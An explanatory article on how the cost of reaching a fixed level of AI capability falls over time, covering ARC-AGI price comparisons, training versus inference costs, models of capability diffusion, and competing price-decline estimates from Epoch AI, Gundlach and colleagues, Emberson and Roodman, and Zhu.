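# How frontier AI capabilities spread from costly systems to cheap mass use

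## Training cost, running cost and the price of a capability

New abilities in artificial intelligence (AI) usually appear first in systems that are expensive to build, expensive to run, or both. The same level of performance then gets cheaper, often within months, as developers release more efficient models and run them on better chips. How fast the price falls matters because price limits who can use an ability and how often. A system that costs thousands of dollars per question may be worth it for a government ministry or a research laboratory but not for a call centre. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text or computer code on request. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

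The price of a high score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell by a factor of about 5,800 in a little over a year. Each puzzle shows a few worked examples using small coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into another and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy, but language models struggled with it for a long time. OpenAI's GPT models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting, often called o3-high. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. A little over a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize result reproduced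 by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

### What is wrong with the comparison

The $3,000 is a shaky estimate, because OpenAI did not publish what the run cost. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the numbers available at the time. The run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at a modest setting, and the expensive setting used roughly 172 times as much computing, which works out at about $2,900 per puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives ARC Prize's early estimate as $3,400 and a later one as $30,000. Without an official price, ARC Prize had begun to estimate the cost of the same run from the rates of other OpenAI models, first o1-pro and then o3-pro. At the o3-pro rate, which it adopted in December 2025, the figure is $4,560 per puzzle, nearly 8,800 times Gemini's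 price.

The choice of starting point is a bigger difficulty. The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle at the expensive setting but only six at the modest one, where it scored 75.7% and cost about $27 per puzzle on the same price list. Measured from the modest run, the price fell by a factor of about 50, not thousands. The last twelve points of score were extraordinarily expensive, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes the preview as applying close to maximum resources to the test. The preview also never became a product, since OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

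The two scores also come from different companies' models, and developers could prepare their models for the test. ARC Prize withholds the 100 puzzles behind both scores from general publication, but the format and a large training set are public. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of that training set. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. By 2025 four leading laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI results, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which also describes new forms of benchmark contamination, where test material or close variants of it leak into training data. Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect better preparation for these puzzles rather than cheaper reasoning in general.

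Scores also have a ceiling, and close to it they are little help in judging which system is better. Two people who took the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and in July 2026 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 97.5% for a model from Anthropic, another leading developer.

Comparing models with similar scores avoids some of this. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's small o4-mini model scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents per puzzle, while its older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a comparable score. That is a roughly 220-fold difference in cost, though both models score far below people.

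### Two kinds of cost

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, until its output improves. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing work that AI chips do, and the developer pays for it once per model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money at every use.

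Suppose training a model costs $100 million. If the model answers ten billion requests, training adds one cent to the cost of each. If it answers only 100,000, training adds $1,000 to each. A model that was expensive to train can therefore be cheap to use if enough people use it. A model can also be expensive because of how it is run, as with the o3 preview. Its training cost was the same whether it made six attempts or 1,024, and the extra score came entirely from inference. Raising performance by using more compute each time a model runs is called inference scaling, and it is a large part of why some capabilities are now expensive to run when they first appear.

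Developers sell inference by the token, a short piece of text that may be a word or part of one. They quote the token price per million tokens, and usually charge more for the output a model writes than for the input it reads. The cost of a task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. At its expensive setting, the o3 preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which at $80 per million comes to $4,560.

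The token price alone can be a misleading guide to what a task costs. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, for a total of 20 cents. Its successor costs half as much, $5 per million tokens, but writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers and uses 200,000 tokens. The task now costs $1, five times as much as before. The higher cost may still be worthwhile if the older model could not do the task at all.

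Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a post by a company that tests and ranks models, describes a milder case of the same thing. Google kept the token price of its new model equal to that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the average cost of a task in the company's tests rose from $0.40 to $0.58, because the model wrote 30% more output and took more turns on tasks that involve a sequence of actions. Its average output of 48,000 tokens per task accounts for only $0.18 of that cost at the quoted rate. Most of the rest is presumably input, since a model working in many turns has to reread the earlier ones. The cost of a task also depends on the effort setting, which users can lower at some loss of performance. At low effort, the same model cost $0.24 per task and scored 52 on the index then in use, compared with 59 at high effort.

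To follow prices over time, researchers track the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which a given level of performance is sold on a given date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that token prices for a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues, who also account for the number of tokens used, found a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten per year, even as the cost of running the best models rose.

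The "given level of performance" in such work is nearly always a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Benchmarks let researchers compare models. Their main weaknesses, as the ARC-AGI-1 case showed, are that developers can prepare for them and that good models score near the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its horizon at 80% will be shorter. Time horizons don't include price, so two models with the same horizon may differ a hundredfold in running cost.

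The price of a model also depends on who can sell it. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so any firm with suitable hardware can offer it to customers. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this competition keeps the price near the cost of the hardware, which makes open-weight prices a better guide to technical progress. A developer that keeps its parameters secret can charge more than the model costs to run, or less to win customers, so a price cut may be a commercial decision that does not reflect technical progress.

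### Existing, undercutting human labour, and spreading

AI forecasts often conflate three events that can be years apart. A capability exists once some system has shown it, at any price. It undercuts human labour once using the system for a task costs less than having a person do it. It is in wide use once many people and firms rely on it.

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, AI systems could score 85%, the mark ARC Prize set for its grand prize, before they cost less than people, who were paid roughly $5 per puzzle. In December 2024 the cost ratio, which is the cost of having an AI system do a task divided by the cost of having a human do it, was about 900 at that score on the current estimate. By early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 85% at a ratio of about 0.1. Wide use never followed, because hardly anybody needs grid puzzles solved. Evidence about how a capability goes from costing less than human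 work to being widely used has to come from paid work.

Whether a capability exists depends on how much someone is willing to spend. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI whom thezvi quotes, argues that today's models can do much more than the products on sale if someone builds a system around them that uses more inference. He wants evaluators to ask what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and good supporting software. Thezvi objects that building such a system is a large part of the cost. When a company sells the system ready-made, users pay only for the $1,000 of inference, so many more people can use the capability, including those who would misuse it.

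Whether an AI system is cheaper than human labour depends on its failure rate and the cost of checking its work, as well as on the token price. Suppose a task takes a skilled person an hour, at $60, and an AI system succeeds on half its attempts, at $6 each. It needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $12 and the cost ratio is 0.2. But if the same person has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, an attempt costs $21 and a finished task $42, which raises the ratio to 0.7. Most of that cost is human time, so making the model more reliable could lower the ratio further than making it cheaper.

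The order of events can also vary. A new ability can appear in a model that is already cheap, so that it costs less than human labour from the start. A firm may also adopt a system that costs more than its staff because the system is faster or works at night. For most routine work, though, wide use has to wait until the system costs less than staff. Even then, it depends on customers' trust, changes in how firms organise work, and enough chips to run the models.

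### Forecasts with and without a price

Whether a forecast includes price often depends on a few words in a definition. The AI Impacts project asks AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that could do every job in the economy would therefore not qualify if it cost ten times the going wage, but would qualify if it cost less than human workers, even if nobody had bought it yet.

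François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This test ignores cost, so a system that needs $4,560 to solve a puzzle can pass it as well as one that needs 52 cents. His foundation's competition is stricter, and its public leaderboard admitted only runs that cost less than $10,000 in total. The o3 preview therefore took first place with its score at a modest setting, while the same model's higher score did not qualify. ARC Prize reserved the grand prize for an efficient, open-source solution.

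Two people who agree about the technology can still give dates years apart if one means the first demonstration and the other means when employers would save money by using it.

According to one argument, a few systems could be enough to gain political influence in the years between those dates, while the capability is still expensive, for instance by advising a leader or persuading legislators and voters. This is because a handful of high-stakes uses can justify almost any running cost. The same few systems could not automate labour broadly, which would take a very large number of copies, each cheaper than the worker it replaced.

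## Models of how capabilities spread as costs fall

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. Small developers can build what only the largest could build before. But the largest can also build something better for the same money, so the small ones may never catch up.

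### The access effect and the performance effect

Chips determine how much compute a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute yields. Pilz and colleagues write the compute budget, or the number of operations available for training, as *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *i* is the investment, and performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). They call the combined relationship, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), compute investment efficiency. Chips and algorithms both improve over time. Training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold each year.

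As efficiency rises, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance (the performance effect).

An example with invented budgets shows the two effects together. A large developer spends $100 million on each training run and a small one spends $1 million. Their budgets stay fixed, and efficiency improves fourfold a year for both. A model that can reliably find errors in long contracts would cost $400 million to train today. The last two columns of the table show what each developer would have to spend today to get the model it can train in each year.

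| Year | Cost of training the contract checker | Large developer's model, at today's cost | Small developer's model, at today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $400 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
| 3 | $6.3 million | $6.4 billion | $64 million |
| 4 | $1.6 million | $25.6 billion | $256 million |
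| 5 | $0.4 million | $102 billion | $1 billion |

The large developer can train the contract checker after one year, and the small one after about 4.3 years. At that point the large developer can still train a model with 100 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as the small one. The 3.3-year delay depends only on the speed of improvement and the ratio between the budgets. If the large budget were ten times the small one instead of 100 times, the delay would be 1.7 years.

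### What narrows or widens the lead

The lead shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement. A voice control that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. If contract checking got no better beyond the $1.6 billion model in the table, the large developer would reach that ceiling in year 2 and the small one 3.3 years later, after which customers would have no reason to prefer the large developer's model. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect without a fixed ceiling. A lead can also disappear at once if the leader publishes its model's parameters or somebody steals them, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

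Unequal access to new methods widens the lead. Large developers employ many of the researchers who find better algorithms, and have become reluctant to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips. If secrecy cut the small developer's yearly improvement from fourfold to 2.8-fold, it would take 5.8 years instead of 4.3 to reach the contract checker, and the gap in effective compute would keep growing. It would stop growing only if the small developer's methods improved as fast as the leader's, for instance because researchers changed employers or outsiders made the same discoveries.

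Leading AI developers have also raised their training budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

A leader whose technical advantage is disappearing may still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into office software they already use. In trading or litigation, where success means beating an opponent, a slight advantage may win most of the rewards. With so many opposing forces, Heim and Pilz concede in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the model, that it is "far from clear" how competition will develop.

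### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually close most of the gap, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. Their "meek" models are those that a developer trains, or a user runs, on a small budget. They measure the gap in loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. From earlier research on scaling they take the formula

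*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is training compute in operations and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent is small, so ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by only about 30%.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together these nearly equal the fourfold improvement in the table. At their rate of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the two developers in the example start with 10²⁵ and 10²³ operations, and the formula gives a gap in loss of 0.15. With fixed budgets, the gap falls to 0.05 after five years, although the large developer still has 100 times the compute. They also consider a case in which the large developer's investment grows 3.57-fold a year. After five years it would spend $58 billion on a training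 run, against the small developer's $1 million, and the gap would still fall to 0.08.

If both developers start with the same budget and only one increases it, the gap between them widens before it narrows. The gap peaks after about 3.3 years with these growth rates, or after about ten years with an older scaling formula. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period of large advantage as a possible "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They warn that small groups could also use this period to accumulate power and influence.

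The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. If prices keep falling at the slowest rate Epoch AI found, a user with a fixed budget per token could run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much data takes about 100 times the compute, so users catch up quickly until they can afford the best model on sale.

The data from Gundlach and colleagues are mixed. Among commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best scores on an exam-style benchmark approached the best scores at any price. But among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models appeared to be constant or growing.

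The convergence argument works only if small developers share in the improvements in chips and algorithms, and if the scaling formula holds well beyond the budgets at which researchers have tested it. Models also have to learn from a fixed body of data, mainly human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since they could acquire skills that human text does not contain. This is a serious limitation, because developers now use trial and error to train models that reason at length before answering. Finally, loss has to reflect what users care about. A model that has learnt arithmetic may have only slightly lower loss than one that hasn't, because sums make up so little of ordinary text.

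### When a small gap still matters

Small differences in accuracy can become large ones in long tasks. If one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 99.9%, their scores on a benchmark of single steps differ by less than one percentage point. But on a job with 100 independent steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the weaker model succeeds 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The weaker model has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps, and the stronger one has the same chance with about 693. This calculation probably overstates the practical difference, since some systems correct their own mistakes and people often check the work. Even so, similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that a cheap model can replace an expensive one on long tasks.

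*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include all three people who made the original convergence argument, turns this into a general rule. It proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Time horizons appear to grow much faster than that, as does reliability when measured by the number of nines in figures such as 99.9%. Halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, but a leader that keeps raising its budget can keep halving it.

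The right measure depends on the use. An engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours mainly wants each piece to be correct, and cheap models will eventually do that nearly as well as the best. An engineer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep benefiting from the most expensive model. In chess, an ordinary smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a bigger computer no longer helps against humans, though it may still help against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that rhetorical persuasiveness, for example, could stay with a few wealthy organisations if more of it is always worth having.

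An overall score can also hide differences between models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a mathematical study of competing developers, treats similar overall performance and similar strengths as separate kinds of convergence. A cheap model could match the leader on average and still be much worse at the one task a customer needs. The study also shows that a trailing developer is certain to catch up if returns on investment are high enough even in the area where they are lowest. Developers may still catch up when returns are lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

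### Whether cheaper AI means less spending

The convergence argument assumes that the leader's budget will keep growing. An Epoch AI essay argues that total spending on AI computing will probably keep rising as the technology becomes more efficient. Its starting point was DeepSeek's V3 model, which the Chinese company trained with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Some commentators concluded that demand for AI chips would fall, while others invoked the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases its total use. The essay warns against relying on the paradox, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use.

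The essay's argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other things, such as human labour, when their relative price changes. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending if the elasticity is above one and a smaller share if it is below one. In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, a tenfold fall in the price of AI multiplies the ratio of AI spending to other spending by 10^(σ−1). With an elasticity of 1.5 the ratio roughly triples, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, people use about three times as much AI relative to other things, so access can widen while the industry's share of spending shrinks.

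The elasticity can change as a market matures. In the United States, spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as computing became vastly cheaper. The share then fell to about 0.6% by the time of the essay. One possible reason is saturation, since people gain little from a second smartphone. Spending on chatbots could also fall as a share of the economy once nearly everyone has a good one.

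So far, spending on AI computing has risen as efficiency has improved, growing more than 1,000-fold during the deep-learning era. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are evidence against the idea that efficiency always lowers spending, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the rise, because companies were also investing in capabilities they expected to sell later.

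The essay predicts that spending will rise much further if AI can replace workers across most of the economy. American workers receive about 60% of national income, roughly 100 times the share spent on computing hardware, and employers could redirect much of what they spend on wages to AI. If progress stopped at today's assistants, the market could saturate, and better algorithms would then mainly save money.

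Rising demand could also make the best models more expensive for a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* considers a shortage in which frontier access costs more and everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models. Those users would not necessarily lose any capability, because small models are improving quickly, but their models would still be less capable than those available to people who could pay for frontier access.

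### Spending the extra compute at each use

The argument changes if developers put most of their additional compute into inference. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) compares two ways of doing this. Developers can use more compute on each customer request, or they can run models intensively during development and train new ones on the results. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is an earlier version of this argument.

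If the extra compute goes into each request, the first human-level systems may be expensive and few. After training a conventional model, a developer can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute to run, those chips can run only 1% as many. The first system that can do a person's job might then cost more than employing the person. Governments could see it demonstrated, and researchers could study its safety, before it had much effect on employment.

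In this case, publishing a model's parameters would spread its abilities less widely, because users would still have to pay to run it. For the same reason, a thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to many customers would save relatively little. But someone who needed only a few answers, such as how to make a biological weapon, could spend heavily on each one, and more of the available models would be good enough for that purpose. Access for everyone else would depend more on income. Ord notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for access to the version of its models that uses the most inference. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and says that rich and poor no longer get the same product in AI.

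How far inference can replace training is still uncertain. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the idea on benchmark data. He estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). In his example, from a test of difficult science questions, the factor is closer to 14. Models in the lower training band needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300.

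On either figure, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in inference could plausibly replace a factor of 1,000 in training. But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. More inference can therefore make up for some missing training, but probably not for a very large shortfall. The point at which extra tokens stopped helping generally rose over time, so this limit may not be permanent.

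The high cost may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, even when users have to pay for it every time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bills can also rise because models are taking on larger tasks, not only because they need more compute for the same work. If a system costs ten times as much because it does ten times as much work, its cost relative to human labour may not have changed.

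### Spending it during training

If developers use the extra inference during training, the finished model can be cheap to run from the start. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to produce answers of the same quality with less reasoning, and then repeats this with the new model. The expensive reasoning happens inside the company, and customers pay only for the more efficient model that results. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger or more expensive one is called distillation.

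Google DeepMind used this method to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next round of searching stronger. After 40 days of training, the program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, it needed much less computation per move, but its rating fell to 3,055, about the level of a professional.

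It is less clear that the cycle works for language models. The rules of Go determine who has won, but there is no such test for a legal opinion or a political strategy. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was yet known to have used the method successfully for language models, and that it might stop producing improvements after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that developers are moving towards using it. Models have been shrinking by roughly half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This makes them cheaper to run, including for generating training data, but developers would have good reason to shrink models even if they only wanted to serve customers at lower cost.

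If the method works, a human-level system could cost less than human labour as soon as it went on sale. Publishing its parameters would then matter much more than if every request were expensive, because anyone with suitable hardware could run the system cheaply. Stolen parameters would be more valuable for the same reason. Before release, however, access would depend on the developer's decisions and security, not on price. Ord warns that a company could greatly improve its best models this way without outsiders knowing, since European rules, for example, require oversight only when a model goes on the market.

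## Price records for a fixed level of capability

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. The range is this wide partly because studies differ in whether they track the cheapest model that reaches a given score or the whole market, and in whether they measure the price of tokens or of whole tasks.

### The cheapest model above a threshold

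*LLMflation*, published in 2024 by the venture capital firm a16z, gave one of the first estimates. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. For a low score, the price fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years, or tenfold a year. For a higher score, the price had fallen by a factor of about 62 since GPT-4 became the first model to reach it in March 2023.

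Epoch AI applied the same idea to six benchmarks in 2025. For each threshold score, it kept only the models that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time, which summarizes the irregular drops as a single yearly rate. Prices are per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output.

One example uses GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. In March 2023 the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score of 33% was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50. GPT-4 Turbo brought the price down to $15 that November, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku brought it down to $0.50 in March 2024. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored well above the threshold at $0.12. The price had fallen by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a 40-fold decline per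 year, while the first and last prices alone give a 26-fold decline.

Epoch AI's slowest and fastest rates of price decline, ninefold and about 900-fold a year, come from two series that both end with Phi 4 at $0.12. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, started at $3.25 in June 2023 and fell 27-fold in 18 months, which is ninefold a year. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond started at $7.50 in May 2024 and fell about 60-fold in seven months. The 900-fold rate extends that seven-month fall to a full year, and no price in the data fell that far within a year. The GPT-4o series also contains only four models, the minimum Epoch AI allowed.

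The median rate of price decline was 50-fold. Excluding prices from before 2024 raised it to 200-fold. Prices may have begun to fall faster, but shorter series also tend to produce more extreme rates.

### The cost of a whole task

Epoch AI excluded models that reason at length before answering, because their heavy token use makes token prices misleading. Gundlach and colleagues included them and priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which any provider sold that model, and took their prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, from archived web pages. They then estimated the equation

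log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score.

The estimate that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year is based only on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, prices fell only about half as fast. Their evidence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models. They had only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, so their estimate there is similar but much less certain.

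Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI also priced whole tasks. Their report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a figure that Epoch AI publicised in September 2026. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article from Pplware, they used five benchmarks: two of mathematics, one of chess puzzles, one of other game puzzles, and GPQA Diamond. The average cost fell by 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year.

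In the report's main example, the price fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each with 81.25% correct, three-quarters of the way from guessing (25%) to a perfect score. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. Pplware dates o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so the interval may have been shorter and the fall even faster.

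Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a new level of performance. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives an average fall of 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year), slowing to 32% after two years (about fivefold a year). Three of the five benchmarks showed this pattern clearly. Costs also fell more slowly on the game puzzles, at 39–43% a quarter (seven- to ninefold a year), than on mathematics, at 50–52% (16- to 19-fold).

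Emberson and Roodman compare AI with earlier technologies. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, and that of computing by 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. They acknowledge that these are prices of fairly uniform products, whereas their AI figure combines many changing services. Their AI data also cover only about three years. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a fall by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

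### A price index for the whole market

Few buyers switch every time a cheaper model appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how list prices changed across the market for text and code models, with the methods statistical agencies use to measure inflation.

Agencies often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. Suppose a company sells a model at $10 per million tokens, then launches a much better one at $10 and leaves the old price alone. A matched-model index shows no change, although buyers can now get a better model for the same price. Zhu's main measure is a hedonic index, which estimates the market price of capability from the price differences between better and worse models, then tracks how the price of the same amount of capability changes over time.

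This requires a single number for the capability of every model. No benchmark covers all of them, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks by a method that testing bodies use to compare people who sat different exams. It assumes that

logit(score) = *a* × (θ − *d*)

plus random error, where θ is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark therefore gets a higher θ than one that scores 60% on an easy one. Ten benchmarks with results from both older and newer models tie the scale together over time.

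Zhu then fitted a second equation to the prices:

log(price) = α + βθ + δ

Here β is the extra price for extra capability, and δ takes a different value each month. The changes in δ make up the index. Zhu estimated the equation repeatedly over 13-month periods because β shrank over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 a year in logarithms), with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year.

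The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but their average capability also rose, by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. Zhu valued that gain at 0.58 a year, based on the premiums buyers were paying for better models. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the fall of 0.51 a year in the price of a fixed level of capability. So developers mostly sold better models at similar prices instead of selling the old ones for less.

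The index fell in steps as new models arrived. February and September 2025 accounted for half of the total fall. Much of the February drop came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and much of the September drop came from GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. The index showed no clear fall from January to July 2026. Its estimated change was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so there may have been a moderate fall, but one much smaller than the previous year's.

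An earlier version of Zhu's study gave a faster rate of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages and all the others from archives, which caused many listings to enter and leave the data at once. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The November version therefore stops in July. Zhu acknowledges making that decision after seeing the August result.

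Zhu's data do not establish that the cost of completing tasks fell. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. But the only available token counts came from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so two-thirds of the observations rely on counts measured later. Three versions of the task index gave yearly log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, each with an interval that includes zero.

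These results are too imprecise to contradict Emberson and Roodman. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that made up the cheapest routes in their data. A better test would need token counts from every month.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it prices | Models it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | Cheapest above a score, without reasoning models | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
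| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | Best value at each score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark tasks | Cheapest route to a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens | All models with prices and benchmark scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |

Following the whole market instead of the cheapest model explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and by 57% a year for those above the 75th percentile. The faster decline is still only 2.3-fold a year, far less than 13-fold.

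Some of the remaining difference may come from pricing tokens instead of tasks. Token prices don't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens, or added costs from models that need more. Gundlach and colleagues give rising token use as one reason their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. But when Epoch AI compared the two measures, the cost of running benchmarks had fallen at a similar rate to token prices. The largest difference was between declines of 200-fold and 400-fold a year for the same level of performance.

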